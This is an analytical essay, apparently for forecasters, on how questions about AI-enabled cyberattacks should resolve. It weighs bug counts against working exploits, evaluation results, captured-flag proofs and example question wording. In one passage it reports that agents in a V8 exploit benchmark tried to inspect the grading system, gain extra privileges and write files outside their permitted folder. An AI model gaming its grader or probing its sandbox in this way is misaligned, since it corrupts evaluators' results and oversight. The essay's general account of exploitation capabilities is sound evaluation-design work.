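An exploit can also succeed on a machine with strong mitigations without defeating any of them. The kernelCTF organisers accepted an entry on their hardened target only if it clearly bypassed their mitigations. An exploit didn't qualify if it used a type of memory error that the mitigations didn't cover. This rule is useful for testing whether AI can defeat a particular mitigation. It is unnecessary for forecasting what attackers can do, because a victim is no safer when an attacker avoids a defence instead of breaking it.

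Normal configurations differ too. If the wording of a question specifies only "a hardened operating system", an exploit for FreeBSD, which doesn't randomise kernel addresses by default, counts the same as one for a new iPhone. The environment also matters: only 21 of OpenAI's 948 root exploits worked in kernelCTF's environment. It is safer to name the product, its version and any defences that must be on.

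### Networks with active defenders

Software can be hardened without anyone watching the network it runs on. One company may keep its machines fully updated but have nobody reading the security alerts, while another may have an excellent security team guarding ten-year-old servers. Attacking the first mainly requires good exploits, and attacking the second requires stealth.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on networks without defenders. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude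 Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The model was still making progress near that limit, so AI Security Institute researchers expected a larger token budget to improve the results.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and no defensive tools, and there was no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

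Even modest monitoring could make a large difference over so many steps. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then removes the attacker, and that these chances are independent. The attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed with a probability of

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

If the attack would otherwise succeed 30% of the time, the defender would reduce that to about 6%. This isn't a prediction for Mythos Preview, because a model that knew about the monitoring might choose quieter steps. But we can't assume the three successes would be repeated on a network with a competent security team.

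Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so the failure doesn't show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

These tests measure something different from ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had to defeat defences built into one program but didn't have to explore a network or move between machines. In AISI's test it had to do both, on systems that were vulnerable by design. Neither result shows that the model could break into a well-defended company through a hardened browser. For that, it would have to defeat the browser's defences and move through the company's network in one attack, while defenders tried to stop it.

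### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI uses the term "well-defended" in the thresholds that guide its safeguards. According to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a model can reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in two ways. One is to write "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". The other is to give people substantial help in breaking into companies or industrial sites by sophisticated means that are hard to detect. A model could therefore reach this level without writing any exploits.

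The definition doesn't specify how often a "working" exploit has to work, or whether "well-defended" refers to the software's mitigations, the people monitoring it, or both. "Remote" is more precise. The 948 Linux exploits from October all work only locally, so on their own they wouldn't meet the first part of the definition.

OpenAI published this definition in December 2025 and said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High". It had reason to be careful, because scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But a "High" label applied as a precaution doesn't prove that the model meets the definition.

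OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at the higher "Critical" level in September 2026, while Irregular found that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened" targets. The two judgements don't necessarily conflict, since "Critical" refers to well-protected systems, and a target can be well protected without having every available defence. But a question about whether AI could "exploit hardened systems" could resolve yes on OpenAI's assessment and no on Irregular's.

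Another possible question is whether OpenAI will classify a model as "Critical". That would be easy to resolve, but the answer would depend on the company's judgement and its current definition as well as the model's ability.

### Captured flags

Bounty programmes and contests often avoid such arguments by asking for a captured flag, as ExploitGym does. In kernelCTF, contestants attack a machine run by Google and submit the flag they find there.

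The contest also has a good way to prove that an exploit for an unpatched bug exists without revealing it. Under the older rules, contestants submitted the flag with a hash of the exploit, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. They handed over the exploit only after a fix was available. Google could then check it against the hash to confirm that they had written it by the time they submitted the flag. A forecasting question with a deadline could use the same method, so that nobody would have to publish a dangerous exploit to resolve it.

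Apple introduced a more detailed system, called Target Flags, in November 2025. Apple's devices choose random numbers each time they start, and a researcher uses these numbers to show how much control an exploit gives. In Apple's instructions, the three levels of control over memory and the processor have separate proofs:

| Claimed ability | What the attacked program must do |
|---|---|
| Register control | Crash with the random value in one of the processor's registers, which hold the data it is working on |
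| Arbitrary read or write | Try to read from or write to the random address |
| Code execution | Jump to the random address, as if the next instruction were there |

All three normally end in a crash, but the crash log is much better evidence than an ordinary one because it contains a number that would almost never appear there by accident. Apple generally doesn't reward some common crashes, such as those caused by a program trying to use an empty memory address. It also rejects attempts to reach the flags by brute force.

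A fourth flag is a harmless entry in the database that records which apps may use protected data. A researcher who changes the entry has shown that an attacker could tamper with privacy permissions. The flag also works for logic bugs, since changing it doesn't require corrupting memory.

Apple and ExploitBench set different standards for code execution. Apple's flag for it shows that the attacker can choose where the program goes next. ExploitBench treats that as a separate, earlier capability and credits code execution only if the attacker's own instructions run and perform a specified action. In ExploitBench's main experiment, GPT-5.5 reached the earlier capability on one bug, so it would have demonstrated code execution once by the standard of Apple's flag, but it never did by ExploitBench's. Apple also requires a working exploit before it pays the maximum reward.

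A flag also doesn't show how the attacker reached it. In ExploitGym, agents often captured the flag through a bug other than the assigned one. Lee and Brumley add that if any program on the machine can fetch the flag by running a helper, the test might reward routes that don't exist in the real product, such as a feature meant only for developers. They therefore tied their proof to the part of V8 that a malicious web page would have to control. As a result, their test works only for V8 and rejects some genuine exploits that finish in a different way.

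AI agents may also attack the test itself. Lee and Brumley's checks flagged 19 cases in which agents tried to examine the grading system or gain extra privileges, and two in which they tried to write files outside their permitted folder. None of these attempts earned credit, but one could have passed for an exploit in a contest with weaker protection.

Flags help filter out false reports. Apple receives many unchecked, AI-generated reports of supposedly serious flaws, and may temporarily stop processing reports from people who send them repeatedly. It still accepts a report from these people if it includes the relevant captured flag or clearly demonstrates the problem in a complete virtual copy of the system.

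A kernelCTF flag is good evidence that an exploit worked on Google's machine, but it doesn't show whether a person or an AI system wrote the exploit. The security company Nebusec says in *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) that its research system, built on language models, has found more than 300 Linux kernel bugs and led to several kernelCTF wins. The system includes automated exploit generation, and one of the wins earned $10,500. Outsiders have to rely on Nebusec's account of how much of the winning exploit the AI wrote, unless the company publishes a full record of what the system and its staff each did.

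## Should a forecast of AI cyber uplift resolve on bugs or on exploits?

Most forecasters care about exploits because of what they imply about cyber uplift, the added ability that AI gives attackers. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so a question has to resolve on something people can check, such as newly found vulnerabilities or working exploits. Exploits are usually the better choice, because many AI-found bugs never help an attacker. Bug counts do have some advantages, though. A captured flag can settle whether an exploit worked, but even a working exploit is only indirect evidence of uplift.

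### The case for bugs

Most disclosed vulnerabilities get a public identifier, a date and a severity score, so anyone can check the count. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* cites about 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, of which around 4,000 were rated critical. That year, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added only about 240 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. There are only a handful of public cases of AI-written exploits in real attacks. With thousands of disclosed vulnerabilities to count, a trend is visible within months, but the answer to a question about an event as rare as an AI-written exploit in a real attack may depend on whether one investigation finishes before the deadline.

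Discovery can also give early warning of exploit capability. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities when it could barely exploit one. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was far better at writing exploits, a month later, so the warning was short. Discovery may not give such a warning again, because Anthropic's September models differed much more in exploitation than in discovery.

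Finding a logic bug is most of the work of exploiting it, so a question that requires a difficult exploit would miss much of what AI can do for attackers. The same is true of careless configuration. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that once "might have gone unnoticed for years" can now be found in minutes. An attacker can often use it immediately, but a key left on one company's server gets no public identifier, so official vulnerability counts also miss it.

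The first objection to counting bugs is that the totals rise with spending, and spending helped drive the increase in recorded vulnerabilities in spring 2026. A forecast question could avoid this by requiring old and new models to search the same code on the same budget. That would compare the models fairly, but the question could no longer resolve from public records, which was an attraction of counting bugs.

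Bug counts also mix trivial flaws with disastrous ones. Counting only high and critical vulnerabilities helps somewhat, but Mozilla, for example, rates bugs as high without checking whether anyone can exploit them. A severity threshold can also exclude bugs that matter. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits when they tested it.

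The most serious problem with counting bugs is that the count rises when defenders search harder, so a rise may mean that software is getting safer. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April 2026 removed bugs that attackers could have used. Supporters of counting bugs can reply that each fix also shows attackers where a flaw was, which endangers everyone who hasn't installed the update. Both effects are real, and a forecaster can't tell from the count which is larger.

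### The case for exploits

An exploit is closer to harm than a bug is, since an attacker can't use a bug without one. Requiring an exploit also excludes bugs that nobody can use. Nearly half of the Linux bugs that agents reproduced in OpenAI's October run did not yield a root exploit.

Mythos Preview could not remotely exploit any of the Linux bugs it found in April, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, considered one of the most important findings for defenders. A later Anthropic model did achieve remote code execution on Linux, though perhaps through quite different bugs. A forecast question about exploits would have reflected this change, but one about remotely triggerable bugs would already have resolved as yes in April.

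One objection to resolving on exploits is that attackers hide theirs, and laboratory results overstate what an ordinary customer could do because laboratories usually test models with the safeguards off. But attackers can do more than an ordinary customer. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. A laboratory result is therefore reasonable evidence of what attackers may be able to do once they have a similarly capable model without effective safeguards, though it is weaker evidence of what they can do now.

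Reports of attacks may also arrive after a question closes. On September 22, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A question that closed at the end of September could have missed a rise that had already begun. A question can allow for this delay by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. Bug counts also need the later deadline, because vulnerabilities can take months to enter the public records. It helps less with exploits, because attackers can keep an exploit secret for years.

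A third objection is that many attacks need no exploit against a hardened target. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses behind the autumn rise were new. The most prominent tool was Artex, one of several frameworks that security professionals built for authorised testing. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

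This objection is correct, but it also applies to bug counts. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password adds nothing to either the bug count or the exploit count. A forecaster who wants to know about harm from all AI-assisted attacks needs a separate question about break-ins.

### Which side gains from each ability?

Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of the Mythos models, argues that AI discovery will eventually favour defenders, while AI exploitation will mostly favour attackers. If so, the bug count could keep rising while the balance shifted towards defenders, which would be a strong reason to resolve the forecast on exploits.

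The argument starts from the attacker's stock of zero-days, meaning the vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and the defender has not. When searching is slow and expensive, each side finds a small share of the bugs and there is little overlap, so the attacker keeps most of what it finds. Chauvin says fuzzing did not change this much, because each program takes work to set up and many important ones remain poorly covered. AI agents are easier to apply broadly. If defenders eventually find nearly every bug, attackers will have almost no zero-days left.

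Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, reached a similar conclusion with idealised models of invasions and cyberattacks. They compare a defender to a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall does little good because the attacker goes around it, so building the second half is worth much more than building the first. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling because, as both sides invest more, the attacker gains first by finding gaps and the defender gains later by closing them.

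A simplified version shows how long the attacker's advantage could last. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, and attacker and defender each find the same share *x* of them, independently. The number that only the attacker has found is

1,000 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

| Share each side finds | Bugs only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 75% | about 188 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | about 10 |

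In this example, the attacker has as many private bugs when both sides find 90% of the bugs as when both find 10%. Defenders are better off than at 10% only once both sides find more than 90%. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they reviewed. If attackers could search equally well and independently, they would still have more private bugs at that level than at 10%.

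Attackers and defenders probably wouldn't search independently. Chauvin expects two sides using the same model on the same code to find many of the same bugs, which helps the defender. Defenders can also search first if AI companies give them early access. In the extreme case where the attacker finds only bugs that the defender has already found and fixed everywhere, the attacker has no zero-days at any level of *x*. The argument depends heavily on how much the two sides' finds actually overlap, which is an empirical question.

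The 70–80% figure is also uncertain. Chauvin argues that most severe vulnerabilities are easy to spot for anyone who reads the right code, so no future model will find as many old bugs in the reviewed programs as Mythos Preview did. He allows for exceptions, such as bugs that depend on precise timing and those in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. The October Linux run casts some doubt on his view, because agents found well over a thousand vulnerabilities in a small part of a kernel that Mythos Preview had already scanned in the spring. The run doesn't contradict him if the earlier scans didn't cover that code thoroughly, which is possible, but it does suggest that people can easily mistake a partial search for a nearly complete one.

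Finding a bug doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed, which is why Chauvin expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027. Many connected devices and industrial systems rarely receive updates, and every update might break something. Suppose the defender publishes a fix for every bug it finds, and a particular machine has 80% of those fixes installed. When each side finds 10% of the 1,000 bugs, the machine is exposed to 90 zero-days and 20 unpatched known bugs, or 110 in all. When each side finds 99%, zero-days fall to about 10 but unpatched known bugs rise to 198, so the machine's owner is worse off, with about 208 in all.

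New software should be easier to protect, because developers can use AI to search it for flaws before release. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog, also argues that this favours defenders, and adds that AI systems might learn to write code with few findable flaws. However, these systems learned from a great deal of insecure code, and the defenders' advantage depends on developers running these searches before release.

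Chauvin expects AI exploitation to help mostly attackers. The main benefit he sees for defenders is that working exploits help them confirm bugs and decide what to patch first. In 2025, there were about 17 critical vulnerabilities for every addition to the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. He attributes the difference mostly to attackers' lack of time, and predicts that when AI does the work, the distinction between exploitable and exploited vulnerabilities will disappear.

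That explanation assumes that critical bugs are generally exploitable and that attackers want more exploits than they have, but neither is certain. A severity score doesn't establish that anyone can write an exploit, and one good exploit for a popular server can keep a criminal group busy for months. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities rose in 2026 but remained far below the number of critical bugs. It is too early to reject Chauvin's prediction because the best models were not widely available to attackers.

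Dave Chismon of the NCSC gives another reason to expect attackers to benefit sooner. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can tell whether to try again. Defensive work often lacks such a clear signal, and a mistake can shut down the system the defender is protecting. A person therefore has to approve many defensive actions, which slows the work.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in 23 attack-and-defence contests, and its results support part of this. Defending agents patched flaws 54.3% of the time, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. Under realistic conditions, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% if they had to keep the service running and to 15.2% if they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers'. The agents date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models,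 but requiring defenders to keep the service running probably lowers their success rate with other models too.

Chauvin also separates writing an exploit in advance from operating inside a victim's network. He thinks bugs will eventually become scarce enough to limit exploit writing, but that AI-run intrusions could remain a problem for much longer. They are especially dangerous for small organisations that were once safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. The NCSC's autumn findings fit this better than a surge in new exploits. A question about exploits may therefore become a worse measure of uplift if attackers rely more on automated intrusions through old weaknesses.

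### How much should each kind of evidence change a forecast?

Suppose "high uplift" means that, over a year, AI at least doubles the number of successful break-ins that attackers could manage without it. A forecaster starts with a 20% probability of high uplift and considers two possible events. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

The first event is that AI finds a serious vulnerability in widely used software. The forecaster gives this a 95% chance if uplift is high and a 70% chance if it isn't, because defenders' AI would find such bugs anyway. If the event happens, the probability of high uplift becomes

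(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 25%

The second event is that AI writes a reliable exploit for a hardened target and someone uses it in an attack. The forecaster gives this a 60% chance if uplift is high and a 10% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the probability becomes

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%

The bug hardly changes the forecast, because it was likely either way. The exploit triples the probability, because it is six times as likely if uplift is high. If the forecaster knows that no such exploit exists, the probability falls to

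(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 10%

Failing to find any serious bug would be even more informative, lowering the probability to 4%. But that outcome was already impossible by 2026, so it is not a reason to resolve a forecast on bug discovery now.

An exploit needs a vulnerability, so a forecaster who already knows about the exploit learns little from hearing that AI can find bugs. The forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the two events as independent and multiply their effects, which would give 67%.

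These results depend on how demanding each question is. A harder discovery question, with a 50% chance of yes if uplift is high and 10% if it isn't, would raise the probability to 56%, almost as much as the exploit question. An easy exploit question, with chances of 99% and 90%, would raise it only to 22%. After OpenAI's October run, a question about whether AI could write any root exploit for an ordinary Linux desktop would have been this easy.

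The drop to 10% also assumes that the forecaster would hear about every exploit. Suppose that only a quarter of them become public in time. The chance of a public report is then 15% if uplift is high and 2.5% if it isn't, so silence leaves the probability at

(0.20 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.975) = 0.17 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 18%

The table repeats the calculation for other reporting rates.

| Share of exploits that become public in time | Probability after a true report | Probability after silence |
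|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 10% |
| Half | 60% | 16% |
| A quarter | 60% | 18% |
| One in twenty | 60% | 19.6% |

When most true cases go unreported, an absence of reports is almost no evidence about uplift. A true report is still just as strong evidence, as long as the reporting rate is the same whether uplift is high or low. But underreporting does weaken reports when some of them may be false. Suppose there is a 2% chance that investigators wrongly attribute an exploit to AI when no true case has come to light. A report would then raise the probability of high uplift to 56% if every true case became public, but only to 33% if one in twenty did, because a larger share of reports would be mistaken. A question that resolves on real attacks therefore needs strong evidence of AI authorship, even though requiring it will make an absence of reports even less informative.

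### Capability and uplift

A proven exploit shows what an AI system can do, but showing uplift requires comparing that result with what attackers could have done without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

For example, the Linux flaw Copy Fail already has many public exploits. A model that writes another one shows some ability, but it barely helps an attacker who could have downloaded an existing exploit. If the model writes a similar exploit for a flaw that nobody else can exploit, it helps the attacker a great deal.

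A capability result can be impressive without settling the question of uplift, and a test published on December 1, 2026 is an example. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both models took control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

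AISI ran the test with safeguards off, no human or AI team responding to alerts, and one important Windows protection disabled. A router mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even without those problems, the test wouldn't have measured uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled team might have broken in without the models, though more slowly and at greater expense, while a beginner almost certainly couldn't have.

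*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the RAND Corporation ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial gave 157 people three multi-step attacks to carry out and compared those who had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 with the half who did not. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. Safeguards were part of the difficulty, since half of the participants with AI had requests refused.

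Newer agents then solved the same challenges by themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, completed each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The earlier participants had up to eight hours. The prompts required no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

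Together, the two studies are good evidence of large uplift for novices on these challenges. The trial shows that novices could rarely complete the harder ones without AI, and the follow-up shows that an agent could do nearly all the work. But RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, so they did not measure how many novices could set one up. An expert who could already complete the challenges would mostly save time.

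A forecast also can't easily resolve on uplift itself. RAND published the trial in May 2026, after agents had overtaken the chatbots it tested. A question tied to a trial like this would probably resolve on results from models that attackers had stopped using.

Another approach is to estimate the effect on the total number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" as

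(attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

If 100 attackers would each make 10 attempts a year without AI, and 150 attackers each make 30 with it, attempts rise from 1,000 to 4,500, a volume uplift of 4.5. But if the success rate falls from 4% to 2% because automated attacks are easier to detect, successful break-ins rise only from 40 to 90, a factor of 2.25. The "without AI" figures are hard to estimate because nobody can observe a 2026 in which attackers had no AI.

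The NCSC said in its autumn findings that the tools AI agents were using gave attackers nothing they didn't already have access to. It still described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. That kind of uplift would not count towards a question about exploits for hardened targets.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attack leave out what AI adds to defence. An agent that makes an attacker three times as productive may not cause three times as many break-ins if other agents are fixing the same networks, so they recommend tests with active defenders.

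## How would different question wordings have resolved in 2026?

The four questions below are illustrations and don't come from a real forecasting site. Each covers calendar year 2026, and the wording gets stricter from top to bottom.

| Name | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bug | Will an AI system find a confirmed high-severity vulnerability? |
| Any test | Will an AI system write an exploit that gains forbidden access in any test? |
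| Hardened target | Will an AI system write an exploit that works at least 80% of the time on a current hardened target? |
| Real victim | Will an AI-written exploit succeed against a real victim? |

The next table applies the questions to five events from earlier sections. "Yes" means public evidence by early December 2026 shows that the event meets the wording, and "no" means it shows that the event doesn't. "Undecidable" means a necessary fact isn't public.

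| Event | Bug | Any test | Hardened target | Real victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two-factor bypass | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| exploit_agent | No | Undecidable | No | Undecidable |
| OpenAI's Linux run | Yes | Yes | Undecidable | No |

The bug and any-test questions would both have resolved as yes by March 6, when Ben Asher and colleagues published their Firefox results. These questions were intended to separate finding bugs from exploiting them, but they would have resolved the same way when AI was much better at the first than the second. None of the five events clearly satisfies either of the stricter questions.

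### Where one word decides the answer

The Firefox exploits count because of the word "any". They worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, so a question about "a test with normal defences on" would have resolved the other way. "Any test" also includes tests that attackers run in private. Google reported in May that some attackers were trying out AI agents in practice environments, apparently to make exploits more reliable before using them. A success there would also count, even though these environments are intentionally vulnerable and only the attackers would know the result.

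Two cells in the bug column depend on what counts as finding a bug. Mythos Preview received the patch for every ExploitBench bug, so it didn't find any of them. exploit_agent worked out flaws from published patches, which the table also doesn't count as finding. But a Google analyst described exploit_agent as automating everything from finding the vulnerability to breaking in. If working backwards from a patch does count, exploit_agent's cell becomes undecidable, because the answer then depends on how severe those flaws were.

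In the hardened-target column, ExploitBench gets a "no" because of the word "current": it uses old versions of V8 with bugs that Google has since fixed. Without that word, the answer would be "undecidable", since some defences were on but nobody published a success rate for the finished exploits. exploit_agent attacked websites that had not installed the latest updates, which is also true of many real victims. John Hultquist of Google says attackers mostly go after "known, unfixed issues" (quoted in Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). A question limited to current software is a good test of exploit writing, but it excludes much of what attackers do.

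In the Linux run, OpenAI's agents produced root exploits for 948 bugs on machines with standard protections on. A question requiring exploits to work "80% of the time" can't be resolved from this run because OpenAI did not publish how often each exploit works. OpenAI also described the target only as "a commonly used Linux distribution", in a passage quoted by The Hacker News, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same version.

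The wording "high-severity" is hard to apply to the two-factor bypass. The only public severity score is one the AI model invented, and nobody can look up an official rating because Google did not name the product. For the Linux run, OpenAI's own researchers review the proposed severity. The table still marks the Linux run "yes" because kernel developers had accepted fixes for some of the bugs and a root exploit is serious on any reasonable scale.

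### What counts as success against a victim?

In the summary of its May report, Google first refers to criminals "using" the two-factor exploit, then explains in the next sentence that they planned to use it and that Google's discovery "may have prevented its use". Based on the first sentence alone, someone could resolve the real-victim question as yes. The OECD's incident monitor describes the attack as "detected and stopped", which would make the answer no. Google's "may have" leaves the question undecidable, and this is the most reliable of the three readings because Google investigated the case.

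A question resolved from headlines would have had yet another answer. SiliconANGLE called the exploit "working" and the first confirmed case of its kind, then reported in the same article that errors had probably interfered with its use. That contradiction also affects the any-test question, because Google describes a script that lets a user get around the login check but doesn't report running it.

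The same thing happened with exploit_agent. Headlines such as *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) each suggest a yes. But Matthews confirms that Google gave no number of successful attacks, and the stolen data on the server doesn't show that the attackers got in through an AI-written exploit. Riley also mentions scripts for removing web shells left by rival attackers, so other intruders may already have broken into some of the websites. The true answer is probably yes, given the Google analyst's account, but a careful resolver would want at least one documented victim.

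Authorship can be just as hard to establish. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, records a breach of Mexican government systems. The attacker told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to exploit a flaw in a tax authority server and run commands on it. This is an AI-used exploit against a real victim, but it is AI-written only if the agent wrote the code instead of running an existing exploit, and the entry doesn't establish which it did.

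Copy Fail raises the same problem for the hardened-target question. The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* quotes a description of the exploit as "very stable and straightforward" on several versions of Linux. The exploit followed a search of the kernel in which a language model ran for "about an hour", but that doesn't establish whether a person or the model wrote the exploit. Changing "write" to "help develop" in the question could make this undecidable case resolve as yes.

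### The clauses a question needs

A question should specify which classes of bug count, as well as the product, its version and the defences that must be on. A web tool in its default configuration with two-factor login switched on is arguably a hardened target, yet a short script that exploits a logic bug might defeat it every time. Including logic bugs makes sense if the forecaster cares about what attackers can do, but not if the aim is to measure how well AI gets past memory defences. Either way, the question must specify the attacker's starting access, because the two-factor bypass required a valid password.

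The AI system's starting knowledge matters as much as what it can access. Ben Asher and colleagues first had Opus 4.6 look for known vulnerabilities in old versions of Firefox. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data. They then switched to the current version so that the model would be searching for bugs nobody could have already reported.

New software doesn't remove the problem completely. According to the subheading of Fadilpašić's article on the Linux run, a third of the flaws "were being publicly discussed". That matches the 299 bugs that kernel developers were discussing after the run, some of which other people had found independently. If a question counts only unknown flaws, someone has to establish whether the AI system found each flaw before it was publicly discussed.

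The question needs to set a clear limit on human help because most cases involve both a person and an AI system. Linux Magazine reports that Lee Jia Jie used AI to help find the flaw in CentOS Stream 9 and to speed up work on the exploit. This helped the researcher, but it doesn't show that the AI could have written the exploit. A reasonable rule would let people set the goal, provide general tools and restart failed runs, but not choose the bug, suggest a technique or edit the code.

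To test reliability, the question could require at least 87 successes in 100 attempts, which would show at least 80% reliability with 95% confidence. The 22-attempt test from an earlier section, which allows one failure, gives the same confidence but rejects many good exploits. An exploit that works 90% of the time would have only about a 34% chance of passing it, compared with about 88% for the 100-attempt test. The longer test adds little work if it is automated.

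Question writers should also specify whose evidence counts. Mozilla was a good outside source for the Firefox bugs because it assigned the severity ratings and fixed the flaws. Its engineers said that a minimal test case, a detailed PoC and a proposed patch helped them trust the reports. A software maker could check an exploit in a similar way, but confirming that a bug is real doesn't show that the exploit written for it works.

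Separate deadlines for events and evidence would also settle cases like the Linux run, which took place in mid-October but became public on November 4. A question with the single deadline "by October 31" could have resolved either way.

Finally, the question needs a rule for withheld details. Requiring full disclosure would exclude responsible researchers who keep an unpatched flaw secret, but accepting any level of secrecy would leave cases like the two-factor bypass open to argument. The rule can allow researchers to withhold the flaw and the exploit code if they publish the version, the defences and the test results.

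### The hardened-target question, rewritten

With these clauses, an example question for 2027 might be: "Will an AI system write an exploit that lets a web page read a protected file on a fully updated Windows computer, through Google Chrome, in at least 87 of 100 attempts?" The question would include the following conditions.

| Clause | Condition |
|---|---|
| Target and version | The newest stable release of Chrome on Windows 11, with every update available on the day the AI system finishes the exploit |
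| Defences | Default settings, with address randomisation, V8's heap sandbox and Chrome's outer sandbox all on |
| Bug class | Any flaw in Chrome or Windows counts, including a logic bug. Stolen passwords and flaws in other programs don't count. |
| Starting information | The AI system may use public source code and documentation. When it starts, no public report, discussion or patch may exist for any vulnerability it exploits, and nobody may give it private information about one. |
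| Human help | People may set the goal, provide general-purpose tools and restart runs. They may not choose the bug, suggest how to exploit it or edit the exploit. |
| Reliability test | The exploit runs unchanged on computers its developer has never used. Each computer restarts before each attempt, and the user opens one page. An attempt succeeds if the exploit returns a new random number from the protected file within five minutes. |
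| Evidence source | Google, or an assessor that the AI developer does not own and cannot veto, runs the test and publishes the result. News reports and the developer's own announcement are not enough. |
| Dates | The AI system finishes the exploit between January 1 and December 31, 2027. The result appears by June 30, 2028. |
| Withheld details | The published result may omit the vulnerability and the exploit code. It must include the software version, defences, number of successes and human help. A result that lacks any of these doesn't count. |

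If no result qualifies by the last date, the question resolves as no. By October 2026, an unreleased Anthropic model had executed code in Chrome after a single click, so the main uncertainties are how reliably a model can do this, how much human help it needs, and whether a developer will arrange an outside test.

If the target were changed to suit each event, all five 2026 events would resolve as no. The Firefox exploits ran without the sandbox. Mythos Preview was given the patches on ExploitBench, and exploit_agent also started from patches. Nobody published a test of the two-factor exploit or a success rate for OpenAI's Linux exploits. The new wording removes every "undecidable" from the column, partly by treating missing evidence as failure.

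### Confirming an exploit without publishing it

An independent assessor doesn't need to publish the exploit, or even keep a copy. The assessor downloads Chrome and Windows from their makers and sets up the test computers, so the developer can't leave a defence off. The developer supplies a hash of the exploit, as in kernelCTF, and a hash of the full record of how the AI system wrote it. The assessor publishes both hashes with a date.

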